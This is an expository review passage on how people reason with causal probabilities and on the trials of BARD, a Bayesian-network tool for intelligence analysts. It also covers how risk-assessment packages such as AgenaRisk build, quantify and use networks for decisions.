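People can get the direction of an inference right but its size badly wrong. Hall, Ali and colleagues (2016), in *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning*, tested only the direction. They told participants that a blown fuse makes the lights go out, that a power cut does too, and that the lights are out and there is a power cut. Participants judged whether the power cut made a blown fuse more likely, less likely or neither. A causal network predicts the answer "less likely", an effect called explaining away.

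The main rival, mental models theory, holds that people list the possibilities that the sentences allow and treat them as equally likely. The sentences here allow five, and the lights are out in four of them. The fuse has blown in two of those four, and in one of the two that include a power cut. The probability that the fuse has blown is therefore a half both before and after people learn of the power cut, so the theory predicts no change. Two experiments favoured the causal network, and the second also ruled out a simpler account in which people encode the sentences only shallowly. Hall and colleagues call the support from their first experiment qualified, because one predicted effect did not appear. That effect was also absent from the study they were replicating.

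Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, measured how much people's probability judgments change with the evidence. Participants learned a fork, a chain and a collision about imaginary economies, weather systems and societies, partly by viewing 32 example cases for each. In the collision, two causes were each present half the time, each produced the effect with probability 50%, and nothing else produced it. If the effect is present, each cause has a probability of 71.4%, which should rise to 100% if the other cause is absent and fall to 60% if the other is present.

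| What people learned, given the effect | Correct change | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| The other cause is absent | +28.6 points | +0.5 points |
| The other cause is present | −11.4 points | +4.9 points |

On average, people hardly explained away. They also treated independent variables as related. In a fork, for example, they judged one effect more likely when the other was present, even though they already knew the state of the common cause. Psychologists call this a Markov violation, after the Markov condition, which Cartwright disputes as a claim about the world. People also updated too weakly, and their answers were on average 4.9 points closer to 50% than the correct ones.

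*Improving Bayesian Reasoning* recounts that the first wave of research, led by Ward Edwards, also found that people change their minds too little. A second wave, led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, found that people often ignore base rates, which can make them change their minds too much, as in the cab puzzle. So people do not always update too weakly.

Kolvoort and colleagues set deadlines of 6, 9 and 20 seconds. The average error was 14.5 points with the shortest deadline and 12.6 with the longest, but shorter deadlines did not increase Markov violations or the failure to explain away. For forks and chains, the data were more than 100 times more probable if deadlines had no effect on the violations than if they had one. Only weak updating seemed to depend on time. It increased as people approached a short deadline, and it was strongest in answers that people gave with low confidence.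 A second experiment, run online, gave much the same results, except that the length of the deadline itself no longer affected weak updating.

These experiments probably understate how far people's judgments depart from the networks' predictions. Kolvoort and colleagues excluded anyone whose average error was above 18 points, the error one would get by answering 50% every time. This removed 15 of the 41 participants in the first experiment and 20 of the 37 in the second. The rule excludes people who tried but reasoned badly as well as people who weren't trying.

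### A sampling model of the errors

Bob Rehder, a psychologist at New York University, and Zachary Davis have proposed that people do carry out something like the network's calculation but stop too early. Their mutation sampler is a version of the simulation that software uses for large networks. It works as follows:

1. The reasoner starts at a combination of states that looks typical. If every cause makes its effects more likely, the typical combinations are "everything present" and "everything absent".
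2. The reasoner considers changing one variable.
3. If the new combination is more probable, the reasoner moves to it. If it is less probable, the reasoner moves only some of the time. For example, a combination one third as probable is accepted one time in three.
4. The reasoner notes the current combination and goes back to step 2.
5. After a limited number of steps, the reasoner answers from the counts.

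With unlimited steps, the counts match the network's probabilities. With few steps, they include too many visits to the starting combinations, which links independent variables. For example, suppose low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high retirement savings. The correct column below uses the counts from Kolvoort and colleagues' fork. The other column adds six visits to each starting combination, an invented number to represent stopping early.

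| Low interest rates, with | Correct count | Count after stopping early |
|---|---|---|
| High savings, small deficit | 9 | 15 |
| High savings, normal deficit | 3 | 3 |
| Normal savings, small deficit | 3 | 3 |
| Normal savings, normal deficit | 1 | 1 |

In the correct column, the probability of a small deficit is 75% whether savings are high (9 of 12) or normal (3 of 4). In the other column, it is 83% with high savings (15 of 18) and 75% with normal savings, so savings seem to be informative about the deficit. The same extra visits also weaken explaining away. In the collision described above, learning that the second cause is present lowers the probability of the first from 80% to 75%, instead of from 71% to 60%.

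*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) tested a surprising prediction of the model on 112 undergraduates. Suppose that interest rates affect both deficits and savings, which both affect job mobility. When interest rates are known and job mobility is not, deficits and savings are independent. If every cause makes its effects more likely, the reasoner can start from "everything present" or "everything absent", and should make the usual error of treating deficits and savings as dependent. If high savings instead prevent high job mobility, interest rates push job mobility up by one route and down by the other, so no combination agrees with all four causal links. With no typical state to start from, the reasoner starts anywhere, and the error should disappear.

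The average Markov violation nearly disappeared when one of the two arrows into job mobility was preventive, whichever one it was. It was 2.5 points, compared with 9.6 points when all four arrows made their effects more likely. The 2.5 points could be chance, though there is only modest evidence that the true figure is zero. This result is good evidence for the typical starting points, because Rehder derived it before running the experiment and few other accounts would predict it. The fitted models add less. With a preventive arrow, the sampler without typical starting points fitted the answers only marginally better than the one with them, and the ordinary Bayesian network fitted slightly better than either.

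The results under time pressure are harder for the model to explain. The fitted sampler takes about 17 steps, and a shorter deadline should mean fewer steps and larger errors. The model also predicts more answers of exactly 50% under pressure, because a reasoner who has not yet visited any relevant combination has no basis for another answer. About 5% of answers were exactly 50%, and the deadline did not change that share. One possibility is that people stop after a few steps however much time they have. That would preserve the assumption that they start from typical combinations, but time pressure would no longer explain the errors.

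### Describing people or correcting them

Some researchers think a model of argument should be able to represent bad reasoning directly. Hunter, Polberg and Thimm (2019), in *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences*, had in mind a program that debates with a person and must guess what that person believes. In an epistemic graph, each node is an argument with a degree of belief. Arrows can mark attack, support or some other influence, and the modeller adds constraints on how the beliefs may vary together.

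In one of their examples, two train passengers have heard a complaint that the service usually runs a little late, while an app predicts that it will be on time. Jill, who is new to the line, trusts the app, so her constraint is that she expects to be on time as long as she believes the app more than the complaint. Jack, a regular, has learned to ignore the app. Two Bayesian networks could represent Jack and Jill as well as epistemic graphs do. Epistemic graphs have a clearer advantage with Robin, a smoker who gives two conflicting reasons for not quitting. A Bayesian network that recorded the conflict could not make both reasons probable, but an epistemic graph can let Robin believe both.

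The argument for keeping a normative standard is that a model fitted to whatever people do can never show that they are mistaken. In a model fitted to the judgments of Kolvoort and colleagues' participants, the presence of one cause would slightly raise the probability of the other. But the participants had seen the cases, including ten in which the effect and the second cause were both present. The first cause was present in six of those ten, so its correct probability was 60%, and anyone who used the participants' higher estimate to make predictions about those cases would do worse.

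A program needs a descriptive model to predict its user's next objection, and NAG used its user network for this. It needs a normative model to check whether an argument should persuade. Rehder's sampler also depends on the normative model, because it performs the network's calculation but stops early.

### The limits of invented cases

In many experiments the researcher simply asserts the numbers or the independence, and participants may not believe them. McKenzie, Wixted and Noelle (2004) argue that it would be misleading to call such participants' answers errors, and they cite findings that people move closer to the normative answer when the task becomes more believable. For example, someone who suspects that a healthy economy improves both trade and savings has a good reason to treat the two as linked. Such doubts can't easily explain Rehder's result, however, because learning that savings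 reduce job mobility should not remove a suspected link between deficits and savings.

In Madsen's studies, participants supplied the numbers, so the good fit shows that their final answers roughly followed from their own ratings. This is evidence that people are fairly coherent about sources, but it doesn't show whether their ratings of the candidates were accurate. Rating a politician's honesty a few minutes before judging a policy he supports may also encourage people to make the two answers agree.

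The networks in these experiments are small, mostly with three or four variables, and Madsen's model fit less well when a second politician spoke. Participants also received every variable and arrow ready-made, whereas people in an ordinary dispute have to work out which considerations matter and whether two sources share a background. People also rarely start from a prior of 50%. Madsen's participants never learned what the policy was, but voters who hear that a candidate supports a tax cut usually already have views about tax cuts.

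## Trials of software that helps people build networks

The people in these experiments made most of their mistakes when combining probabilities, which software can do for them. Somebody still has to build the network, and commercial courses in how to do it last two or three days. BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) is meant to teach beginners to build networks in a few hours and to let them do so in groups. Kevin Korb and Ingrid Zukerman, who had worked on NAG, developed it with Ann Nicholson and others at Monash University. David Lagnado and Ulrike Hahn led the London group that wrote most of its test problems.

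The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for the work through a programme called CREATE. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) explain in *Individuals vs. BARD* that intelligence analysts usually work alone and without special tools. As an example of what can go wrong, they cite the reports on weapons of mass destruction that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. IARPA funded four university teams with different approaches, and BARD was the one that used Bayesian networks.

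### Six steps from problem to report

Nicholson and colleagues divide the work into six steps:

1. Users read the problem, then list the hypotheses it raises and the evidence that bears on them.
2. They turn these into variables, choose the states of each one, and mark the target variables.
3. They draw the arrows. The software moves the variables around so that causes sit above or to the left of their effects, which makes it easier to compare two people's diagrams.
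4. They fill in the probability tables, using either percentages or words. The words come from the official standard for US intelligence reports, in which "very likely" means 80% to 95%.
5. They enter evidence and see how the probabilities change. The software writes a short summary in English of what the evidence did to the target variables.
6. They write a report under headings that the software supplies, with reminders of things people tend to leave out, such as how probable each hypothesis was before the evidence.

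Users can return to an earlier step at any time. If they leave probabilities blank, the software divides the remaining probability evenly among the states. This is convenient for a first draft, but it means an unfinished network gives answers that look as definite as those from a finished one.

BARD's group process comes from the Delphi method. In a standard Delphi exercise, group members never meet and don't know who the others are. Each gives an answer, a facilitator sends back a summary of all the answers, and members may then revise their own. The facilitator usually averages the final answers. Nicholson and colleagues cite a review which found that Delphi generally does better than open discussion for short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities, though nobody had tested it on complex reasoning problems.

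Bayesian Intelligence (2016), a company that trains people to build networks, had already used Delphi with tuberculosis experts, who gave their arrows in one program and their probabilities in another. BARD puts everything in one place and drops Delphi's rounds, because several rounds at each of six steps would take too long. Users work under pseudonyms and must publish their own attempt at a step before they can see anyone else's. They can then read, discuss and copy other people's work and move on at their own pace. Because they see individual answers directly, the biases that Delphi is meant to prevent, such as clinging to the first answer one sees, may come back.

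### One person working alone

In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, Cruz and colleagues describe the first trial, which left out the group features. They recruited 59 people through University College London and gave 29 of them the software and the other 30 blank Word documents and general advice on reasoning with probabilities. Everyone worked on three problems over two days under exam conditions, with two and a half hours for each problem and bonuses of up to £250 for the best performers. The problems were invented intelligence puzzles that included traps such as explaining away, and a network of seven yes-or-no variables was enough to solve one.

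Nine markers from outside the project scored the reports against a list of points, with two markers for each report. Some marks were for answering questions stated in the problem, and the rest were for background and justification. The effect in the table is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the control group's standard deviation.

| | With the software | Controls | Effect |
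|---|---|---|---|
| All marks | 48% | 32% | 0.85 |
| Explicit questions only | 48% | 20% | 1.62 |

Korb and colleagues give the second effect as 1.4. The software group did better on each of the three problems. The published 95% intervals, 0.53 to 1.17 and 1.24 to 2.00, look too narrow, because they seem to have been calculated as if the 177 reports were independent, although each person wrote three. Cruz and colleagues also ran a model that allows for this. Its results imply intervals of about 0.4 to 1.3 and 0.9 to 2.3, so the advantage is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

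The cause of the software group's advantage is less certain. That group had up to 3.5 hours of training and the controls had 1.5 hours. Some difference was unavoidable because the software takes time to learn, but the controls could have spent the extra time practising with pen and paper. The software group also wrote under the headings and reminders that BARD supplies, which Nicholson and colleagues had found in earlier testing to improve reports. The headings and reminders probably aren't the main explanation, since reminders help mostly with justification and the gap was widest on the explicit questions.

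The dates people signed up for determined their group, and the two groups came in different weeks, so the assignment was not properly random. The markers could also see that reports came in two formats, although nobody told them which group produced which format or what the study was about.

Even with the software, people earned less than half the marks. Korb and colleagues attribute such low scores to the marking scheme, which gives marks for specific observations that few people think to write down. That can't explain the 48% score on explicit questions, where participants knew what they had to work out and had all the numbers they needed. Scores also varied more among people with the software than among the controls. This may be because some people built the right network and others didn't, but the markers scored only the reports, not the networks.

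### Learning from other people's diagrams

Crawford, Bolger and colleagues (2020) tested the group process separately in *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*. People with a little training drew diagrams for two reasoning problems. Each person then received six other diagrams for the same problem, rated them on a seven-point scale, and could revise their own. The researchers scored every diagram by how many changes it would take to turn it into a model answer.

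Both the revised diagrams and the top-rated ones were better than the first attempts. Korb and colleagues report effects of 0.5 to 1.3. Rating worked better than revising, and Crawford and colleagues thought it was also quicker and easier. People often seem able to recognise a better diagram than the one they drew, even when they don't manage to fix their own.

The groups were simulated. The researchers selected the six diagrams from those made by similar people who had done the task earlier, so how much a participant could gain depended on that selection. Participants picked their variables from a list and entered no probabilities. Some of the improvement in the revised diagrams may have come simply from looking at the problem again.

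### Teams against individuals

The trial of the complete system ran online for five weeks. Korb and colleagues randomly assigned 256 people, 198 of them to 25 teams using BARD and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. IARPA had chosen individuals as the comparison because analysts normally work alone. The controls also learned the best pen-and-paper methods for probability, such as counting cases out of a large number of people. The Smoking and Cancer problem took one week. Kernel Error and Cyberattack, which the London trial had also used, each took two weeks, with new evidence in the second.

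| Problem | Individuals | Teams | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 27% | 57% | 1.6 |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 23% | 47% | 2.2 for both parts |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 18% | 62% | |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 10% | 23% | 1.4 for both parts |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 19% | 34% | |

The percentages are average shares of the available marks. Korb and colleagues expected the teams' lead to grow in the harder second part of each problem. It did for Kernel Error but not for Cyberattack. To check whether the markers favoured BARD's format, they disguised some reports from each group as reports from the other, and this made no detectable difference to the scores.

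These are very large effects. IARPA's targets were 0.25 for the first phase of the programme and 1.0 for the last. But the effects compare a team using BARD with a person working without it, and much of the difference could come from working in a team.

Picking the best of several reports could account for part of BARD's effect. BARD teams had about five active members, and the facilitator could submit whichever member's report looked best. If the facilitator did not submit anything, the software usually sent in the report with the highest average rating from the members. This happened for 23 of the 114 team reports. If five people each wrote a report alone with ordinary software and their scores followed a bell curve, the best of the five would on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A team would not always recognise its best report, so 1.16 is an upper estimate of the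 effect of picking alone. That is most of the effect for Cyberattack and about half of the effect for Kernel Error.

Korb and colleagues lacked the money and participants for a third group, in which teams would have used Google's software. They consider it highly unlikely that those teams would have done better than the BARD teams on these problems. That seems right, but the trial can't show how much better the BARD teams would have done.

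Korb and colleagues also argue that the benefits of networks and teamwork add together, because the average effect in this trial, 1.7, was about double the 0.8 of the London trial. The raw scores only weakly support this. Teams with BARD earned 41% of the marks overall, less than the 48% that Londoners earned working alone with it. The effect doubled because the controls scored much lower, 17% compared with 32% in London. Korb and colleagues suggest that the London participants were abler, and that working in a laboratory for cash bonuses made them try harder. If so, comparing the effects in the two trials is a poor way to measure the benefit of teamwork.

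The effects were also calculated from different spreads of scores. On Cyberattack, the teams led by 13 and 15 percentage points, slightly less than the 16 points between the groups in London. The effect was still larger, 1.4 against 0.85, because the controls' scores were bunched near the bottom of the scale, and the same lead gives a larger effect when the standard deviation is small. With the London controls' standard deviation, the Cyberattack effect would have been about 0.7.

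### Who dropped out

About half of the participants left before the end of the team trial, but two accounts give different numbers. Nicholson and colleagues report that the BARD group fell from 198 people to 145 and the control group from 44 to 23. Losses of 27% with BARD and 48% without it would make the software look much better at keeping people interested. Korb and colleagues' week-by-week attendance table shows the BARD group falling from 198 to 105 and the control group from 58 to 28, which are losses of 47% and 52%.

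The two sets of control figures can be reconciled. Of the 58 controls who began, 44 handed in a report in the first week, and 23 completed both parts of the last problem. So Nicholson and colleagues started counting the controls after 14 had left, but counted the BARD group from the beginning. Their figure of 145 for the BARD group doesn't appear in the attendance table, where only 140 people in that group finished the training. The table is probably right, and it shows hardly any difference in dropout between the groups.

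Dropout affected the two groups differently. Each control participant who left meant one fewer report, whereas a BARD team that lost a member could still write one. Korb and colleagues also reshuffled the teams before each problem to keep up their numbers, and 21 teams were still working in the last week. Most of the BARD group's dropouts left early, with 29% of the group leaving during training compared with 12% of the controls, so the people who stayed may have been unusually keen. However, the control group's average rose when weak participants left. Korb and colleagues doubt that dropout explains much of the gap between the groups, which is plausible given the gap's size. They add that IARPA wanted an optional tool for analysts who liked it, so self-selection would matter in practice anyway. This is reasonable for IARPA's purposes, but the trial can't show how an average analyst would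 do if an agency made BARD compulsory.

### Problems with exact numbers

All the problems gave precise probabilities and had a known correct solution. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, a study of the reporting standard for US intelligence, explains that the first stage of IARPA's programme used problems whose descriptions contained everything needed to solve them, so that answers could be marked against a standard.

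The problems used in the trials suit Bayesian networks very well. Korb and colleagues compare the software to a calculator, which gives the right result as long as people enter the numbers and operations they believe are correct. The trials tested whether beginners can build a network when a text gives them the numbers. A working analyst has to estimate how likely an informant is to be lying without being given the number, and may well leave out something important. BARD has tools for collecting and combining uncertain estimates from several people, but neither trial used them. Nobody has measured whether the automatic explanations help.

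### No independent test

The people who built BARD ran all three studies. To get an independent test, IARPA had its own testing team design a large experiment comparing the four CREATE systems. The volunteers received little or no pay, and so many dropped out, whichever system they were using, that IARPA stopped the experiment before it produced any usable data. Dropout during training was roughly proportional to the length of the training. Korb and colleagues had expected high dropout, so they ran a smaller trial and paid the participants.

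IARPA then continued with only one of the four projects. The University of Melbourne says this was its own system, SWARM, in which groups write and improve arguments together. IARPA ended the programme in February 2020, and its summary of the results uses SWARM as its example and does not mention BARD. Neither source explains why IARPA chose the project it did, so the choice is weak evidence about how well BARD works.

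Nobody seems to have published a later trial of BARD, or an independent one. The 2022 journal version of the paper by Nicholson and colleagues still relies on the initial experiments and limits its claim to "suitable problems". Several of the researchers moved on to a three-year project on explaining networks to people.

*Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks* (Mascaro, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a later project by a team that included some of BARD's developers. They built diagrams of how the disease progresses with 35 medical experts, who gave 126 hours of their time. The team considered using BARD but chose Zoom meetings led by an experienced modeller, to make the work as quick and easy as possible for the experts. The experts did not have to learn any software, and the modeller could deal with problems as they came up. The team spent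 most of its effort deciding which variables and arrows belonged in the diagrams, and left the exact probabilities to be worked out later from patient data.

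## How risk-assessment software builds and runs a network

BARD's designers made it for beginners, while professional modellers usually work in one of a few general packages. Hugin comes from Aalborg in Denmark and grew out of a 1980s project on diagnosing nerve and muscle diseases. The Canadian firm Norsys developed Netica, and GeNIe began at the University of Pittsburgh. BayesiaLab, from the French firm Bayesia, is mainly for learning networks from data. Norman Fenton and Martin Neil, professors at Queen Mary, University of London, developed AgenaRisk and founded a company, Agena, to sell it.

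In all five packages, the user draws the variables and arrows, fills in the probability tables and enters whatever is known about a case, and the software recalculates the probabilities of everything else. Agena's product page, *Deliver your own Bayesian network applications in the cloud*, lists the other features of its current version, including ready-made formulas for tables, diagrams for choosing between options, sensitivity analysis, and web forms that hide the network from the people who use it. To build or use a model, people need to understand where the numbers in the tables come from but not the algorithms, which Fenton and Neil therefore leave to the appendices of their textbook, *Risk Assessment and Decision Analysis with Bayesian Networks*.

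### Choosing variables and reusing idioms

Fenton and Neil (2004), in *Combining evidence in risk analysis using Bayesian Networks*, work through a problem faced by the operator of a critical system, such as a transport network or a nuclear installation, who buys components from outside suppliers. The operator must accept or reject a new component based on how many safety-related failures it is likely to cause in ten years. There may be few or no test results, and the other evidence is a mixture of opinions and counts.

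The target variable is the number of failures. The buyer may be able to observe the quality of the supplier, the complexity of the requirements, how heavily the system will use the component, the quality of the testing and the number of faults the testers found. Variables that nobody observes connect these to the target, such as the number of latent faults, meaning all the faults in the component, found or not. AgenaRisk can hide these variables from the buyer. The network includes them because they break one hard question into easier ones. Few engineers could say how often a component will fail given a good supplier and a clean test, but many could say how often a good test team finds a fault that is there.

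Modellers rarely start from a blank page. They reuse idioms, which are small network fragments for common patterns of reasoning. Neil, Fenton and Lars Nielsen described five of them in 2000:

- The measurement idiom has the true value of something and the accuracy of the measurement as parents of the measured value. Here, the latent faults and the chance of finding each one are parents of the number of faults found.
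- The cause-consequence idiom links a process to its result, as heavy use leads to more failures.
- The synthesis idiom combines several variables into one summary, such as the overall quality of the supplier's solution.
- The induction idiom estimates a rate from similar past cases and applies it to a new one.
- The reconciliation idiom connects two separate estimates of the same quantity.

Researchers have since added idioms for court evidence.

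### Filling the tables

If there are enough records, software can fill in a probability table by counting. *BayesInsights* (2026), a network of software delivery at Bloomberg, got its probabilities this way, with a small correction so that unseen combinations did not get a probability of zero. Sometimes a standard formula can replace the table. If testers find each latent fault independently with the same probability, the number they find follows the binomial distribution, and the modeller doesn't have to fill in any rows.

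For the quality of the solution there are no records and there is no obvious formula. Suppose it has five states, from very low to very high, and depends on the supplier's quality and the complexity of the requirements, each also with five states. The number of probabilities that somebody has to supply is

(states of the child − 1) × (the product of the numbers of states of the parents)

which gives 4 × 25 = 100. The subtraction is there because each row adds up to 100%, so the last entry follows from the others. A third parent with five states raises the count to 500, and a fourth to 2,500. At one minute per judgement, 500 would take an expert more than eight hours. One crowded variable can dominate a whole network. In an eight-variable model of whether patients in India will consult an Ayurvedic doctor, by Rahul and Chowdhury (2026), in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational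 Decision Support*, 54 of the 99 numbers belong to the one variable with four parents.

The noisy-OR rule reduces the count to one number per cause, the probability p that the cause, if present, would produce the effect by itself. The effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, so

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … over the causes that are present

Suppose heat alone makes a component fail with probability 30%, vibration with 20% and a power surge with 50%. With all three present, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 72%. Modellers usually add a "leak", a small probability that an unlisted cause produces the effect, which requires only one more number from the expert. The journey network used this rule without a leak, so it could not account for the traveller who was late on a dry day with clear roads.

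The rule doesn't suit a variable such as supplier quality, which is never absent. For variables whose states run from low to high, AgenaRisk offers ranked nodes ("node" is another word for a variable). The software puts the states on a scale from 0 to 1, so that with five states "very low" covers 0 to 0.2 and "very high" covers 0.8 to 1. The expert then chooses a formula for combining the parents, a weight for each parent, and a variance that sets how loosely the child follows them.

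Suppose an expert gives supplier quality a weight of 3 and simplicity of the requirements a weight of 1, and sets the variance at 0.01. These three numbers replace the 100 probabilities the expert would otherwise have to supply. If supplier quality is very high (midpoint 0.9) and simplicity is medium (midpoint 0.5), the weighted mean is (3 × 0.9 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.8. The software centres a bell curve on 0.8 and cuts it off at 0 and 1. About 49% of the curve falls in "very high", 49% in "high" and 2% in "medium". AgenaRisk repeats this for several points within each parent's interval and averages the results, which widens the distribution a little.

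Where one bad factor spoils everything, a weighted minimum is suitable and the mean is not, because the weighted minimum stays near the lowest parent value. If the supplier is at 0.9, simplicity is at 0.1 and both have a weight of 5, the weighted minimum is (5 × 0.1 + 0.9) / 6 ≈ 0.23, whereas the mean is 0.5.

A rival method, the weighted sum, averages whole probability distributions instead of positions on a scale. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* gives an example with three five-state parents, which have 125 combinations. For each state of each parent, the expert chooses the states of the other parents that would naturally go with it and gives the child's probabilities for that combination. The expert fills in 15 rows, or only 5 if the parents usually go together, and every other row is a weighted average of these. If the child is "high" 80% of the time when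 all the parents are very high and 5% when all are very low, and the first parent has half the total weight, then the child's probability of being "high" when the first parent is very high and the other two are very low is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%.

### The same experts, two sets of tables

*Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods at a Brazilian software laboratory, using one network to rate possible features for an app and another to rate screen designs. The two versions of each network had the same arrows and priors and used judgements from the same pair of experts, so they differed only in how the larger tables were completed.

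Both methods gave joint first place to the designs the team had actually chosen, but the probabilities behind the rankings often differed widely.

| Design | Method | Low value | Medium value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rejected) | Weighted sum | 77% | 3% | 20% |
| | Ranked nodes | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 2 (chosen) | Weighted sum | 21% | 3% | 76% |
| | Ranked nodes | 0% | 6% | 94% |
| 6 (rejected) | Weighted sum | 24% | 6% | 70% |
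| | Ranked nodes | 0% | 95% | 5% |

Part of the reason is probably the arithmetic. When a design has good and bad features, averaging the distributions gives high chances of both a good and a bad result, with little in between, as in the row for design 6. Averaging positions on a scale gives a single peak in the middle. Perkusich and colleagues also found that the ranked-node formula fitted the experts' judgements worst in the table that directly produces these figures, the one for overall value.

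The weighted sum matched the experts' expectations in 13 of 15 invented scenarios, and ranked nodes matched them in 8. This is weak evidence that the weighted sum is more accurate, because the experts reviewed the weighted-sum tables with a facilitator in the room, whereas they supplied the ranked-node inputs remotely in spreadsheets. The comparison also relied on the experts' own expectations, and nobody measured how valuable any design turned out to be.

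### Numbers on a continuous scale

The number of failures or the length of a program can take thousands of values, and older packages made the modeller divide this range into fixed intervals in advance. Fenton, Radlinski and Neil's *Improved Bayesian Networks for Software Project Risk Assessment Using Dynamic Discretisation* shows how this distorted forecasts in a model of software defects that Philips and other companies had used. The last interval for program length ran from 500,000 to 10 million lines, and the model treated every length in it as the midpoint, 5.25 million. A 1% chance that a program's length fell in this interval therefore added about 52,000 lines to the average forecast. If the program would have been barely over 500,000 lines, that chance should have added only about 5,000.

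Dynamic discretisation lets the software choose the intervals afresh for each case:

1. It calculates the variable's probabilities with the current intervals.
2. It finds the interval where a flat step is the worst approximation to the true curve, and splits it in half.
3. It repeats these steps until the remaining error is small enough or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.
4. It does the same for every other numeric variable.

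The intervals are narrow where the probability is high and wide where it is low. In one scenario, the average forecast of defects left after testing and repair fell from 668 with fixed intervals to 179 with up to ten rounds of splitting, and to 161 with up to 25. The average calculation time rose from 13 seconds to 19 seconds and then to about two minutes, on an ordinary PC of the time. Fenton and colleagues say that the change corrected a pessimistic bias they had noticed in other projects, but they do not compare the new forecasts with real defect counts. The method makes the arithmetic more accurate but does not improve the probabilities that the experts supplied.

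### Entering a scenario and reading the output

Before the user enters any evidence, the component network gives a 48% probability of no failures in ten years and a 1.2% probability of more than 50 failures. These probabilities describe the whole population of components the buyer might consider. The buyer accepts a component only if the probability of no failures is at least 95%.

Suppose the supplier's quality is very high, the requirements are of medium complexity and the system will use the component heavily. The probability of no failures rises to 70%, which is too low for the buyer to accept the component. If testing of the highest quality then finds no faults, the probability passes 95% and the buyer accepts. If the buyer later learns that the testing was of very low quality, the probability falls back to roughly where it was before the test, and the buyer rejects the component.

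A smaller version with invented numbers shows how the measurement idiom produces this reversal. Suppose 70% of such components have no latent faults and the rest have three. If the testers find each fault with probability 90%, they miss all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. A clean result then gives

P(no faults | none found) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.001) ≈ 99.96%

If the testers have a 5% chance of finding each fault, they miss all three 86% of the time, and the same clean result gives a probability of only 73%.

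The software can also work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes. Fenton and Neil enter "no failures" and heavy use as if they had observed them, and the network infers that the requirements were probably simple and, less strongly, that the supplier was good. When they also enter complex requirements, the network infers that the supplier is almost certainly of high quality. They conclude that any other supplier would be an intolerable risk.

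That conclusion doesn't follow from this calculation, because it confuses the probability of a good supplier given no failures with the probability of no failures given a poor supplier. Suppose 90% of suppliers are good, and good ones deliver a failure-free component 60% of the time and poor ones 40% of the time. After a failure-free component, the probability that the supplier is good is 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 93%, even though poor suppliers are not much worse. To find out whether a poor supplier is too risky, the buyer should enter "poor supplier" and read the probability of failures.

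### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs the answer depends on. In the simplest kind, which varies the evidence, the software sets one variable at a time to each of its states, records how much the target's probabilities change, and ranks the variables by the size of the change. In the component network, when testers have found nothing, changing only the quality of the testing moves the probability of no failures from about 70% to above 95%.

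The second kind changes the probabilities in the tables, and it matters more when those probabilities are guesses. The small model, after a clean test, can again serve as an example.

| Share of components with no faults | Chance of finding each fault | Probability of no faults after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 50% | 94.9% |
| 70% | 5% | 73% |
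| 50% | 5% | 54% |

The expert's opinion of the supplier's components almost entirely determines the output when testing is poor, but hardly affects it when testing is good. A buyer with a 95% threshold therefore needs to know whether the testers find more or fewer than half of the faults, and would waste time refining the 70% figure. Analyses like this usually change one number at a time, so they can miss the combined effect of modest errors in two different tables.

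### Decision and utility nodes

Choosing between options takes more than probabilities, so packages add two kinds of node to the network, which then becomes an influence diagram. A decision node lists the options open to the user. A utility node has a table that gives a value, often in money, for each combination of option and outcome. The software calculates the average value of each option, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, and recommends the option with the best average.

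Suppose accepting a component with latent faults would cost the buyer £2 million, accepting a fault-free one would cost nothing extra, and rejecting the component would mean paying £200,000 more for a proven alternative. The small model's probabilities give the following expected costs.

| What the buyer knows | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| No test | £600,000 | £200,000 |
| Good test (finds 90% of faults), none found | £900 | £200,000 |
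| Poor test (finds 5% of faults), none found | £537,000 | £200,000 |

The buyer should accept the component only after a clean result from the good test. The same table can be used to work out how much each test is worth. Without a test, the buyer would reject the component, at a cost of £200,000. With the good test, there is a 70% chance of a clean result, after which accepting costs almost nothing, and a 30% chance of finding faults and paying the £200,000. The average cost is about £60,500, so the good test is worth up to £139,500. The poor test is worth nothing, because the buyer would reject the component whatever the result. In risk-assessment packages, this calculation is called value of information.

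Utilities also determine the decision threshold. With these costs, accepting is better whenever the probability of no faults is above 90%. The threshold would be 95% if accepting a bad component cost twenty times as much as rejecting a component. By the same reasoning, the 98% threshold in Sam's doping case implies that banning an innocent athlete is 49 times as bad as clearing a guilty one.

### How far experts agree on the numbers

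Many of the probabilities in such networks come from one or two people. In *Probability Assessments from Multiple Experts*, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues checked some of the probabilities in a network they were building to help vets across the European Union detect classical swine fever, a highly infectious disease of pigs. The network had 32 variables, and a single Dutch expert had supplied all of its more than 1,100 probabilities. Between December 2006 and May 2007, they visited six other countries and asked 38 pig experts for some of the same probabilities. Each question described a case in veterinary terms, beside a scale with both numbers and words such as "probable".

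The other experts' estimates of the probability of tear marks in a pig with early swine fever and no other infection ranged from 15% to 95% and averaged 58%. The Dutch expert had said 29%. For all six probabilities that the paper analyses, the Dutch figure was below the ten-percentage-point range that the others chose most often.

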